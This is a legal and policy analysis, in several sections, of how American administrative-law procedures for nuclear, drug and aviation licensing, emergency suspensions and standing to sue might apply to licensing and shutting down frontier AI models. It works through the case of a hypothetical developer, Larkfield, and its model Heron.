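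The FDA can deny the hearing if the company's evidence raises no genuine and substantial issue of fact. The Supreme Court approved this practice in 1973 in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, reasoning that a hearing would be pointless if the company had no studies of the kind the law requires. But the Court held that Hynson had submitted enough evidence to be entitled to a hearing.

The practice lets the FDA avoid unnecessary hearings, but it also lets the agency judge whether its own reasoning is open to dispute. Vanda Pharmaceuticals applied in 2018 to market its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag. The FDA turned it down in 2019 and issued a final refusal in 2024 without a hearing. The D.C. Circuit set that refusal aside in August 2025 because Vanda had raised factual disputes that the FDA could not dismiss on the written record alone. The ruling came almost seven years after Vanda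 applied and gave the company only the right to further proceedings.

Outsiders have less leverage over drug approvals. The FDA often asks an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss a new drug in public, and anyone may ask to speak at the meeting, but the committee's advice isn't binding. In 2020, a committee strongly rejected the evidence for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, but the FDA approved it the following year.

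Anyone can also file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from some action. The FDA must respond within 180 days, but the response can be that it needs more time. It took almost fourteen years to reject a 2002 petition to withdraw the abortion drug mifepristone. A petitioner who loses can sue under the APA, if it has standing, but cannot demand a trial-type hearing before the FDA approves a drug. (Separate rules govern the emergency withdrawal of a drug already on sale.)

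Brand-name drug manufacturers were using citizen petitions to delay cheaper generic competitors. In 2007 Congress responded by barring the FDA from delaying a generic drug's approval because of a petition unless a delay is necessary to protect public health. AI developers would have a similar incentive to delay their rivals' approvals, and could present a commercial objection as a safety concern.

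### Larkfield's model under each system

Suppose Congress copied one of these systems for the invented company Larkfield. The Commerce Department had refused Larkfield's model, Heron, because the model might help novices attack power grids.

| | Nuclear system | Drug system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand a hearing on the refusal | Larkfield; affected outsiders can seek to join | Larkfield; outsiders can take part only if there is a hearing |
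| What Larkfield can contest | The deficiencies the department identified | Disputed facts that could change the result |
| What an outsider can do about an approval | Force a hearing with one specific, supported objection | Speak at an advisory meeting, file a petition, and possibly sue |
| Likely time for a refusal | No fixed total; the NRC's proposed reforms would barely change these cases | About nine months of time limits, plus the hearing and briefs |
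| Likely delay to an approval | 8 to 14 months for a contested case under the NRC's proposal, partly during the review | None from a hearing that an outsider demands |

Larkfield itself would have a right to a hearing under either system, though it might do better to retest Heron with its safeguards on and apply again. When the NRC refused the nuclear start-up Oklo's first application for lack of information in January 2022, 22 months after it was filed, Oklo chose to prepare a new one.

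The systems differ more if the department approves Heron and a safety group objects. Under the nuclear system's rules, the group could argue that the testers never tried Heron against a common type of grid controller, but not that advanced AI is too dangerous to release. To be that specific, the group would need to see the test file, much of which the department might treat as confidential. It would also need some equivalent of living within 50 miles of a reactor, which is hard to define for a model that people can use anywhere.

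The nuclear timetable would also delay an AI developer more than it delays a reactor builder. Much of an 8-month hearing can run alongside an 18-month technical review, but if testing a model takes one or two months, almost all of the hearing is extra delay.

A long hearing before release makes most sense where nobody can undo the release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can keep copies whatever a court later decides. If Heron runs only on Larkfield's own servers, the government could let it launch and hear the safety group's case immediately afterwards. The public would be exposed to the model's risks until the hearing ended, so this would suit a dispute about weak evidence better than one about an imminent attack.

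The federal government's current approach to AI is faster than either system but includes no hearing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release within twelve days, by 8 July, but OpenAI had no published test to meet and no formal refusal to appeal. The think tank accepts that presidents may need power to restrict a model temporarily, and wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when they use it.

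### The MONITOR Act

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the approval requirement into law. Hashim and colleagues note that under the bill, independent verification organisations would test models, not government evaluators.

The design of a hearing matters more when regulators use private testers. If a verification organisation concluded that Heron was dangerous, Larkfield would want to see the organisation's methods and raw results, and to question the people who ran the tests. If an official adopted the organisation's conclusion without examining it, there might be nobody at Larkfield's hearing who could explain the evidence.

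Under the APA, an agency must hold a formal, trial-type hearing on a licence application only if another statute calls for a decision on the record after an opportunity for a hearing. Otherwise, the agency generally has to decide the application within a reasonable time and briefly explain a refusal. A licensing bill that promised only "an opportunity for a hearing" would leave room for dispute about which kind it required. The NRC's predecessor once thought the Atomic Energy Act required formal hearings in every case, but the prevailing view now is that informal ones are enough for almost all licences.

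Due process may not guarantee a hearing to a first-time applicant, because it protects an existing entitlement, not the mere hope of getting a licence. Larkfield would have a stronger claim if the law required the department to approve every model that met a stated test than if it left approval to the department's discretion. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the due-process risk to AI licensing negligible, but still advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

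### Is a model licence a restraint on speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment poses a greater legal risk. A law that forbids publication until an official approves it is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing law starts to resemble film censorship.

The leading case on licensing procedure, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), was about film censorship. Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, although Maryland conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system did not assure him of a prompt court decision. Mark and Scher draw on *Freedman* and related cases to derive four safeguards for a licensing scheme that restricts speech.

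- **Clear standards.** The law must tell officials when to approve and when to refuse. "Unacceptably dangerous" would leave Larkfield guessing, while a defined level of help to an attacker, measured by a published method, would not.
- **A prompt decision.** The department would need a short, fixed deadline. It could not keep Heron off the market by leaving the application open.
- **Prompt court review.** A judge would have to be able to rule quickly. Vanda's experience with the FDA would be hard to defend if the product were a film.
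- **The burden on the government.** The department would have to justify its refusal. In drug licensing, the company has to show that its product is safe.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for AI. If testers cannot tell whether Heron would help an attacker, the side with the burden loses, whether that is Larkfield trying to prove safety or the government trying to prove danger. A law could require Larkfield to supply test results and a safety case, then require the department to persuade a judge that its refusal was justified. For emergency orders, the July version of the FRONTIER Act similarly puts the burden on the Commerce Secretary at an expedited hearing, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

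Later cases have limited *Freedman*. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, the controlling opinion still required a prompt decision and prompt review but did not make the city bear the burden in court. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) held that *Freedman*'s procedural safeguards do not apply to content-neutral permit systems, which regulate matters such as time and place without regard to the message. These systems still need adequate standards and access to a court.

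A model licence might not count as content-neutral, because safety tests often examine what a model writes. A regulator that refuses Heron a licence because it explained how to disable a substation is reacting to the content of its answers. Mark and Scher accept that a court could therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to pursue a compelling interest by narrowly tailored means. They think a rule against models helping with biological weapons could survive, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills. They expect courts to be more sceptical of a rule based on the risk that developers lose control of a model.

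The contrary view is that releasing a model is conduct. Mark and Scher argue that weights are instructions to a machine that nobody reads or discusses number by number, although the human-written code used to train a model is probably protected. Courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as partly expressive but still allowed a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted its function.

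However, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel struck down export licensing for encryption source code, partly because it lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding. The case also concerned code that programmers read, so it is a weak guide to how courts would treat model weights.

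Even if courts treated weights as a machine, licensing could still raise First Amendment questions, because people use models to write and to receive information. The Center for American Progress also warns that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. If the department refused Heron because it could disable substations, the government would have a good argument that it was regulating a tool. Larkfield would have a strong First Amendment claim if officials offered to approve Heron once it stopped criticising the president, but it would need some record of the offer to prove it.

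## Emergency shutdown orders and hearings held afterwards

A licensing hearing takes place before a model reaches the public. But if a danger is discovered after millions of people have started using the model, the regulator may want to shut it down that day. For more than a century, the Supreme Court has read the Constitution to let officials act immediately against some dangers, provided the owner gets a real hearing afterwards. Most disputes are about how urgent the danger must be and how long the owner must wait for that hearing.

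### From spoiled poultry to a suspended banker

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry for destruction because they believed the meat had gone bad. The company refused, and the inspectors stopped all business at its warehouse. The company argued that there was no emergency because the poultry would keep for three months in storage, leaving ample time for a hearing.

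The city won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). The Court reasoned that somebody would have to guard the barrels of food until a hearing was held, and that the legislature could largely decide whether a hearing should come first. But the inspectors' opinion did not bind the company, which could sue them afterwards. They would then have to prove to a jury that the food was bad. The Court also called the closure of the whole warehouse arbitrary and indefensible, although the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point.

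The U.S. Supreme Court extended the principle to a harmless product in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). Between September and December 1948, federal officials had ordered eleven seizures of Nutrilite, a food supplement made from alfalfa, watercress, parsley and vitamins. They objected to the sales booklet, an early version of which credited Nutrilite with curing or greatly helping complaints from ulcers to deafness. Justice William Douglas held that the distributor was not entitled to a hearing before the seizures, because each seizure began a court case in which the distributor would get a full hearing. He wrote that a hearing at some stage is enough when only property is at stake.

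Justice Robert Jackson dissented. The trial court had found that officials brought cases in widely separated parts of the country to harass the company and damage its business before any trial, and the majority neither overturned that finding nor discussed it. An AI developer has the same reason to worry about a regulator's power to act before a hearing, because a hostile official can do most of the damage before a judge examines the official's motive.

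The Court has since become stricter about urgency. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), it treated seizure without a prior hearing as an exception for cases where an important public interest requires very prompt action and a government official decides under a narrowly drawn law. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), it required a hearing before the government seized a house over a drug offence, because the owner could not move or hide the house. Neither case involved public health, so the poultry decision still stands, but *Ewing*'s broad statement about property is no longer reliable. Judge Lin's demand for evidence of urgency in the Anthropic case fits the later decisions better.

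The law challenged in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) required federal inspectors to stop a surface mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief and had to receive an answer within five days. The order lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine. The Supreme Court upheld the system, partly because the law defined imminent danger closely enough to restrain inspectors. Mine operators pointed out that reviewers had overturned some of the orders, but the Court took this as a sign that the reviews worked.

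In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), by contrast, the Supreme Court found the wait for a hearing unlawful. New York had suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Court accepted that the positive test justified suspending him before a hearing. But the law set no deadline for the hearing and then gave the racing board another 30 days to decide, so Barchi could serve the entire suspension before anyone considered his defence.

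In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him. The law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. The Supreme Court accepted that delay because the grand jury, which was independent of the agency, had already found probable cause. An AI regulator could try to rely on an outside laboratory's findings in the same way, but its argument would be weaker if its only evidence was its own test.

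### Should officials call the developer first?

The test that Lin applied to Anthropic comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials ended George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, without an in-person hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistake and how much additional safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

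Eldridge lost his case. The officials had relied mainly on routine medical reports and had let him reply in writing. A claimant who won the later hearing also received full back payment, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*.

Now suppose Larkfield's hypothetical model, Heron, is on sale and has millions of users. A government tester reports getting it to write a working attack on power-grid software. Larkfield suspects the tester used a version without safeguards, but hasn't seen the report. The Commerce Department can suspend Heron now or spend 24 hours going through the test with Larkfield's engineers. The June letter on Fable 5 rested on a similarly disputed finding, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes.

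Larkfield's private interest is its revenue and contracts. Users would suffer too, but probably could not demand a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A court could still count users' losses as part of the public interest.

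The risk of a mistake is a reason for the regulator to call the developer before ordering a shutdown. Doctors' reports on a disability follow a standard format, whereas the result of a single test of an AI model may depend on the settings used, and engineers could perhaps rerun it within hours. The government's reason for not calling first is the harm that might happen while they talk.

As a rough illustration, suppose a mistaken suspension costs Larkfield and its users $10 million a day for the 30 days until a hearing corrects it, or $300 million in total. If there is a 30 percent chance that a day's conversation would expose a mistake, the conversation saves $90 million on average. If an attack would do $1 billion of damage, waiting is worthwhile unless the chance of an attack during those 24 hours exceeds 9 percent.

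| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Expected cost of waiting | Expected saving from talking | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory result, with no sign of misuse | 0.1% | $1 million | $90 million | Talk first |
| Attackers are already using Heron against a utility | 20% | $200 million | $90 million | Suspend first |
| The method is circulating online | 1% | $10 million | $90 million | Talk first |
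| The same, but Heron has few users and a suspension costs $100,000 a day | 1% | $10 million | $0.9 million | Suspend first |
| The same few users, but Larkfield blocks questions about grids during the talks | 0.05% | $0.5 million | $0.9 million | Talk first |

Talking can also become riskier. If Larkfield were about to publish Heron's weights, the government could lose its only chance to contain the model by waiting a day.

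A quick hearing afterwards also makes immediate suspension easier to defend. If the hearing came after five days instead of 30, a conversation beforehand would save only $15 million in the widely used case, and a 1.5 percent chance of attack would justify suspending first.

No court would decide a case this way, and officials are least likely to know the figure that matters most, the chance of an attack that day. Under *Mathews*, courts also judge a procedure by how it works in typical cases. Congress would need to set a default rule, such as requiring officials to call the developer before ordering a shutdown unless a senior official explains in writing why a day is too long to wait.

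### Grounded pilots and a diabetes drug

Aviation has long had a fast review system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates of pilots, mechanics and airlines, who can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency. In an ordinary appeal, a pilot can keep flying until the Board decides, but if the FAA declares an emergency, the pilot must stop flying immediately.

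The timetable comes from the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020) and the Board's rules, published in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. Drug law grants a comparable power but sets far fewer deadlines.

| | Aviation certificates | Approved drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency in which air safety requires the order to take effect immediately | An "imminent hazard to the public health" |
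| Who decides | The FAA | The health secretary, who cannot delegate the decision |
| Who hears the challenge | An NTSB judge, then the Board, then a federal appeals court | The health department at an expedited hearing, then a court |
| Deadlines | 2 days to contest the emergency and 5 more for a ruling; a hearing within 30 days of the appeal and a final decision within 60 | None in the statute for holding or deciding the hearing |
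| Burden of proof | The judge assumes the FAA's allegations are true when reviewing the emergency; the FAA must prove them at the full hearing | The manufacturer must prove safety once the FDA raises a serious question; in court, challengers must show that the secretary acted arbitrarily |

Congress added the quick review of emergencies in 2000, after the FAA grounded the air-show pilot Bob Hoover for medical reasons that other doctors disputed. According to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, none of the first 24 petitions succeeded. Six failed on procedural grounds. The chief judge rejected the other 18 after taking the FAA's factual claims as true and considering only whether the agency had abused its discretion.

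One petitioner, an aircraft dispatcher named Baird, sent the FAA certified details of her training in March 2000 to answer its doubts. The FAA did not respond for about five months, then suspended her certificate as an emergency. The judge found the silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the FAA's finding of an emergency. In another case, the most recent alleged violation was 17 months old. The judge ruled that a serious matter could be an emergency even if it was not urgent.

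The Board has since dropped the abuse-of-discretion test, and its rules now expressly allow a pilot to submit affidavits and other records about whether there is an emergency. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) describes a successful petition by a pilot whom the FAA accused of refusing a drug test by leaving the testing facility early. He showed that he had passed another test there within about three hours, and the judge suspended the order. But judges still assume at this stage that the FAA's allegations are true. The FAA defended this assumption, arguing that a judge cannot investigate the facts within five days and that the full hearing comes soon anyway. In 2012 the NBAA, a business-aviation association, called the rule fundamentally unfair and noted that the Board had cited a lack of resources to hold hearings on these petitions.

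This assumption would work badly for AI. Larkfield's main objection is that the tester switched off Heron's safeguards. A judge who had to accept the department's account of the test could not consider that objection until the full hearing, even though rerunning the test might settle it in an afternoon. The Transport Workers Union proposed a better rule in its comments to the NTSB, which would require the FAA to show that it is likely to win. A judge reviewing an AI order would also need quick access to the model and to an independent tester.

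The full hearing is a stronger check on an emergency order. The National Transportation Safety Board is not bound by the Federal Aviation Administration's findings of fact. In one case, the Board found the emergency revocation of Air Trek's carrier certificate unsupported and later awarded the company its legal fees.

But thirty days is a short time to prepare a technical defence, and pilots often waive the fast timetable, which the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* says they may do at any time. The certificate stays suspended while they wait. *Hurry Up and Wait*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes a pilot in Alaska who waived the deadlines in December 2015. A judge ruled against him the next September, and the Board took until June 2023 to reject his appeal. The association calls the case highly unusual. The Board has only three judges and a vacancy, according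 to the NTSB's *Office of Administrative Law Judges*, and even strict deadlines depend on having enough people to meet them.

The power is also prone to overuse. Hassing writes in *Acting unethically?* that the FAA lets investigations drag on, then alleges that a pilot is unqualified and declares an emergency to avoid a rule against complaints more than six months old. Hassing is a lawyer for the pilots' association, so he is not neutral, but the early cases support his concern about old allegations.

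By contrast, no health secretary used the drug power until July 1977, when Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Lawyers commonly cite phenformin as the only drug suspended this way.

A consumer group had petitioned for the suspension in April. In May, the FDA held a public hearing, at which manufacturers and doctors spoke, and began the ordinary process of withdrawing the drug. It estimated that this process could take another six to twelve months and that between 10 and 700 people might die in that time. Califano's order gave the companies 90 days to end general sales and arranged limited distribution to the few patients whose benefits from the drug outweighed the risk.

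Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that a danger known for so long could not be imminent and that clearer labels might have been enough. In *Memorandum and Order* (1977), Corcoran, a federal district judge in Washington, refused to block the suspension. He held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary process could finish, even if there was no crisis. He was most troubled by the patients who would lose their treatment, but gave more weight to the lives that the suspension might save.

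Corcoran's definition would suit a slow, measurable danger from an AI model, such as repeated bad medical advice. A danger of that kind gives officials less reason to act before hearing from the developer. Califano had three months to hear from the manufacturers and still acted well before the ordinary process would have ended. The estimate's range, from 10 to 700 deaths, also shows that a court may accept considerable uncertainty when officials quantify it and explain where the numbers came from. An AI regulator, however, might have no comparable record of past injuries.

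### What to write into an AI emergency law

An expiry date stops a temporary order from becoming a permanent ban, but the hearing deadline has to fall before that date. If the department suspended Heron for two weeks and scheduled the hearing for the fourth week, Larkfield would be in Barchi's position, because the suspension would end before the hearing. The department could then issue another two-week order. A safer rule would require the hearing before the order expires and allow a renewal only on new evidence or after a judge agrees.

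Written findings would have to justify the claim of an emergency. For Heron, they should identify the test and model version, estimate what could happen during a normal hearing process, and give the date officials learned of the problem. That date would make it harder to present a 17-month-old concern as urgent. The department might need to keep some details of an attack method secret, but it could still tell Larkfield which safeguard had failed.

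The choice between a full shutdown and a partial restriction resembles the choice between acting against 47 barrels and acting against the whole warehouse. Larkfield might block questions about grid software or limit Heron to customers it can identify, so that a hospital could keep using it to summarise patient notes. A partial restriction works only if it holds. If the tester's complaint is that users can get around Heron's safeguards, another safeguard from the same company may not be reassuring, and the department would be right to test it before relying on it.

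A company could get a chance to fix the problem before a shutdown order is issued or while it is in force. One law firm suggested to the NTSB that certificate holders should be able to fix the condition that caused an emergency, and under the mining law, a stoppage already ended once the operator had removed the danger. Larkfield would need a defined test to pass and a deadline for the department to run it. Without the deadline, a company could fix its model in a day and then wait weeks for permission to switch it back on.

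Compensation is the hardest part to design. The 1908 decision relied on the owner's right to sue the inspectors, but federal law now generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions. Air Trek recovered its legal fees, but the statute that allows such awards excludes large companies. A developer might permanently lose its customers during a mistaken suspension, so a later hearing would repair much less of the harm than back payments could have for Eldridge.

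Fully compensating developers for mistaken shutdowns might make regulators too cautious, since suspending a popular model on good but incomplete evidence could cost the government billions. Congress could instead provide compensation only when the order had no reasonable basis, or when officials ignored evidence the developer had offered. Some companies would still bear the cost of regulators' honest mistakes, but officials would have a financial reason to contact the developer before issuing an order.

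## Who may sue over an AI decision

A developer can nearly always sue the regulator over a refusal or a shutdown order, but someone who believes the regulator has approved a dangerous model often cannot sue, even if the approval broke the law. The difference comes from the standing requirement, which federal courts derive from Article III of the Constitution.

A plaintiff must show a real and personal injury that has already happened or is likely to happen soon. They must also show that the government's decision is probably the cause (causation) and that a court ruling would probably relieve the injury (redressability). Larkfield would easily meet these requirements if the Commerce Department refused to license Heron, because the refusal would cost it sales and a judge could order a new decision.

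### Customers and rivals

Suppose another company sells hospitals a note-taking program built on Heron. The department has not ordered that company to do anything, but two rulings from 20 June 2025 would help the company sue over the refusal.

In *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), fuel producers challenged the federal approval of California rules that made carmakers build more electric vehicles. California argued that electric cars had become so popular that carmakers would not increase their production of petrol cars even without the rules. Seven Supreme Court justices held that the fuel producers could sue, relying on common-sense economics and on California's own forecast that the rules would cut petrol demand by more than $10 billion in 2030. One extra dollar of revenue would have been enough to show redressability, meaning that a win in court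 would likely remedy the producers' injury.

The Court also refused to demand sworn statements from carmakers about how they would respond, partly because a regulated company may not want to antagonise its regulator. Larkfield might have the same worry, in which case the note-taking company could sue without Larkfield. Courts have not settled how far down the supply chain this reasoning applies. Skadden's *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing* (2025) suggests that more distant businesses should file evidence of what a regulation costs them. A hospital that had only planned to try Heron would need that evidence more than the company that built a product on it.

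Besides standing, a plaintiff needs a right to sue under a statute. In *Food and Drug Administration v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), the FDA had refused to authorise a popular e-cigarette. Tobacco law lets "any person adversely affected" by a refusal go to court, and the Supreme Court held that this included shops that would have sold the product. But if the FDA withdraws an approval, only its holder can sue. An AI law copied from this one would let the note-taking company challenge a refusal but not a withdrawal, even though a withdrawal could hurt it more because it would already have customers.

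The shops also gave Reynolds a wider choice of courts. Suing alone, the manufacturer could have filed in Washington, D.C., or in the circuit that covers its home state of North Carolina. It filed in the Fifth Circuit instead by joining with a Texas shop and a Mississippi trade association. An AI developer could recruit a customer for the same purpose unless the law sends every case to one court.

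A rival developer might contest an approval, though it has no reason to contest Larkfield's refusal. Losing sales to a competitor is an injury, and the rival could argue that the department skipped a required safety test. A competitor might therefore be able to enforce a safety law when citizens who fear harm cannot. But judges sometimes object that Congress did not write a statute to protect the plaintiff's kind of interest. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit turned away waste-treatment firms that wanted stricter environmental rules, because their interest was in winning customers. A rival would also choose its cases for commercial advantage, as brand-name drug makers did with their petitions against generics.

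### The citizen who fears a catastrophe

The people with the strongest safety objections usually have the weakest claim to standing. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion asked the Supreme Court to overturn the FDA's decisions to relax its rules on mifepristone. None of them prescribed or used the drug. The doctors argued that they might have to treat women with complications against their consciences, but federal law already let them decline. They also feared losing time and paying more for insurance, which the Court thought too speculative. The associations cited the money they had spent on studies and petitions, but the justices unanimously rejected that too, reasoning that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". An AI safety group that spent half its budget analysing Heron would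 fail for the same reason.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) also makes it harder to sue over harm that has not yet happened. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups feared that the government would use a surveillance law to intercept their calls to foreign contacts. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' fear fell short because it depended on officials choosing to target their contacts, using this law rather than another, winning a secret court's approval, and then intercepting the plaintiffs' own calls. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead.

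A citizen worried about Heron must prove a similar chain of events. Somebody must get around the model's safeguards, choose to attack a power grid and succeed, and the blackout must hurt this citizen. Courts are reluctant to guess at the choices of strangers, including the criminal in this case. Redressability is also doubtful if a rival's equally capable model is already on sale, since blocking Heron might not prevent the attack.

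### Can a small probability be enough?

The most helpful precedent for a safety group is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The agency had allowed farmers to keep using some methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The council, an environmental group with nearly half a million members, argued that the extra ultraviolet light would give some members skin cancer.

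At first the court dismissed the case. It had considered the risk year by year, and calculated that the group would wait about 12,000 years for the first death among its members. It changed its mind after the EPA's own expert explained that a lifetime figure was more appropriate. The lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule was about 1 in 200,000 according to the pesticide industry, and 1 in 129,000 according to the EPA. Multiplied by the membership, those figures implied two to four cancers, and the court held that this was enough. (NRDC then lost on the merits.)

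Suppose a safety group with 500,000 members claims that approving Heron adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster. The table compares a grid attack that seriously injures one American in 100,000 with a catastrophe that kills everyone. The AI figures are invented.

| | Risk to each member | Expected victims among 500,000 members | Chance that any member is a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, industry's figure | 1 in 200,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
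| Methyl bromide, EPA's figure | 1 in 129,000 | 3.9 | 98% |
| Grid attack | 1 in 100 million | 0.005 | About 0.1% |
| Catastrophe that kills everyone | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.1% |

The grid attack falls far short of NRDC's numbers. The larger catastrophe exceeds them on both individual risk and expected victims, but a judge might still hesitate because of the figures in the last column. Skin cancers occur more or less independently, so in a large membership it is nearly certain that somebody will fall ill. An AI catastrophe is a single event, and recruiting more members does not make it more likely. A judge would probably find standing if the test were expected victims, but not if it were whether an injury was likely to occur.

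Later cases favour the second judge. When the consumer group Public Citizen challenged a tyre-safety rule as too weak, the D.C. Circuit (2007) asked it for evidence of both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase was included. The court dismissed the case the following year. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to assume that some unnamed member of a large group would probably suffer harm. That refusal may matter less where every member faces the danger, and its effect on NRDC's victory is debatable. In his article *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2011), Mank acknowledges that his reading of that effect had changed somewhat since an earlier article.

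Proving the risk may be a bigger problem for plaintiffs than its size. The EPA and NRDC relied on the same quantitative model, and the two lifetime risk estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5. Experts on AI catastrophe have no shared model, and their estimates can differ by a factor of thousands. A court could hardly determine which estimate a plaintiff had proved.

The regulator's own figures would be the best evidence, as California's forecasts were for the fuel producers. If the department had recorded an estimate that the added chance of a grid attack was 1 in 50, a safety group with members who depend on home ventilators would have a serious argument for standing. But a department that knew this would have a reason not to record an estimate.

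### When the regulator does nothing

Even a plaintiff with standing may be unable to challenge a regulator's refusal to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the FDA declined. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, because the agency has to decide how to use its limited resources. Congress can make such refusals reviewable by writing a statute that tells the agency when it must act.

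*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned off-road vehicles on federal land that officials had a duty to preserve. The Supreme Court held that judges can compel only a specific action the law requires, and cannot supervise how well an agency pursues a broad goal.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text published by Rep. Trahan's office, contains both mandatory and discretionary provisions. The Under Secretary "shall" issue rules on safety frameworks within 180 days, so somebody with standing could sue if the deadline passed. But the Commerce Secretary "may" issue an emergency order and is not required to. A licensed verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who has no duty to act on the referral. A developer under an order can apply to have it lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

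Outsiders might not even learn that the Secretary had ignored a warning. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, but not decisions to take no action against a model, and it exempts the verifiers' reports to the department from freedom-of-information requests.

Asking an agency to make a general rule is more promising than asking it to act against one company. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states, cities and environmental groups challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Five Supreme Court justices found that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were taking its coastal land. It was enough for standing that American rules could slow climate change, even if they could not stop it. The majority also gave the state "special solicitude" as a sovereign, and held that courts can review an agency's refusal to make rules, though only with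 great deference.

A state that owned hospitals or power lines might use *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) to challenge an agency's refusal to write AI safety rules. It would still have to prove an injury, which may be harder than it was for Massachusetts, because that state was already losing land. The Supreme Court has since become less willing to let states sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, even though they had shown that the federal policy cost them money.

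### Does this make regulators too lenient?

If the department refuses Heron, it must defend its reasoning against a company that can afford excellent lawyers, whereas perhaps only a competitor can sue over an approval. An official who is unsure about a case therefore has a reason to approve, and courts will mostly correct mistakes that hurt developers. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made a related complaint in her *Diamond* dissent, warning of a perception that "moneyed interests" get relief more easily than ordinary citizens do.

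However, officials fear blame for harmful approvals as well as lawsuits. Critics have long argued that the FDA is too cautious because the public sees the victims of a bad drug but not the patients who died waiting for a good one. An AI regulator would also fear approving a model that caused a disaster. That fear is a less reliable check on lax approvals where disasters are rare, because an official who wrongly accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk will look right 999 times out of 1,000.

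The Supreme Court defends its rule by arguing that elected officials should settle disputes about risks the whole public shares. In *Alliance* it rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue, and wrote that a court is not "a legislative assembly, a town square, or a faculty lounge". This defence has considerable merit, because judges have no special skill at estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and if every worried citizen could sue, opponents of AI could delay every approval.

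The defence is persuasive when the dispute is about how much risk to accept, but much weaker when the plaintiff complains that the department approved Heron without running a test that Congress had required. Elected officials have already decided that the test must be run, and the plaintiff wants a court to enforce their decision.

### Giving the public a way in

A citizen-suit clause, common in environmental statutes, gives "any person" the right to sue over certain violations, but Congress cannot use it to waive the constitutional test for standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court rejected a suit under such a clause by conservationists who hoped to see endangered animals abroad again but had no definite travel plans. Article III does not bind state courts, so a state could let more people challenge its AI regulator in those courts.

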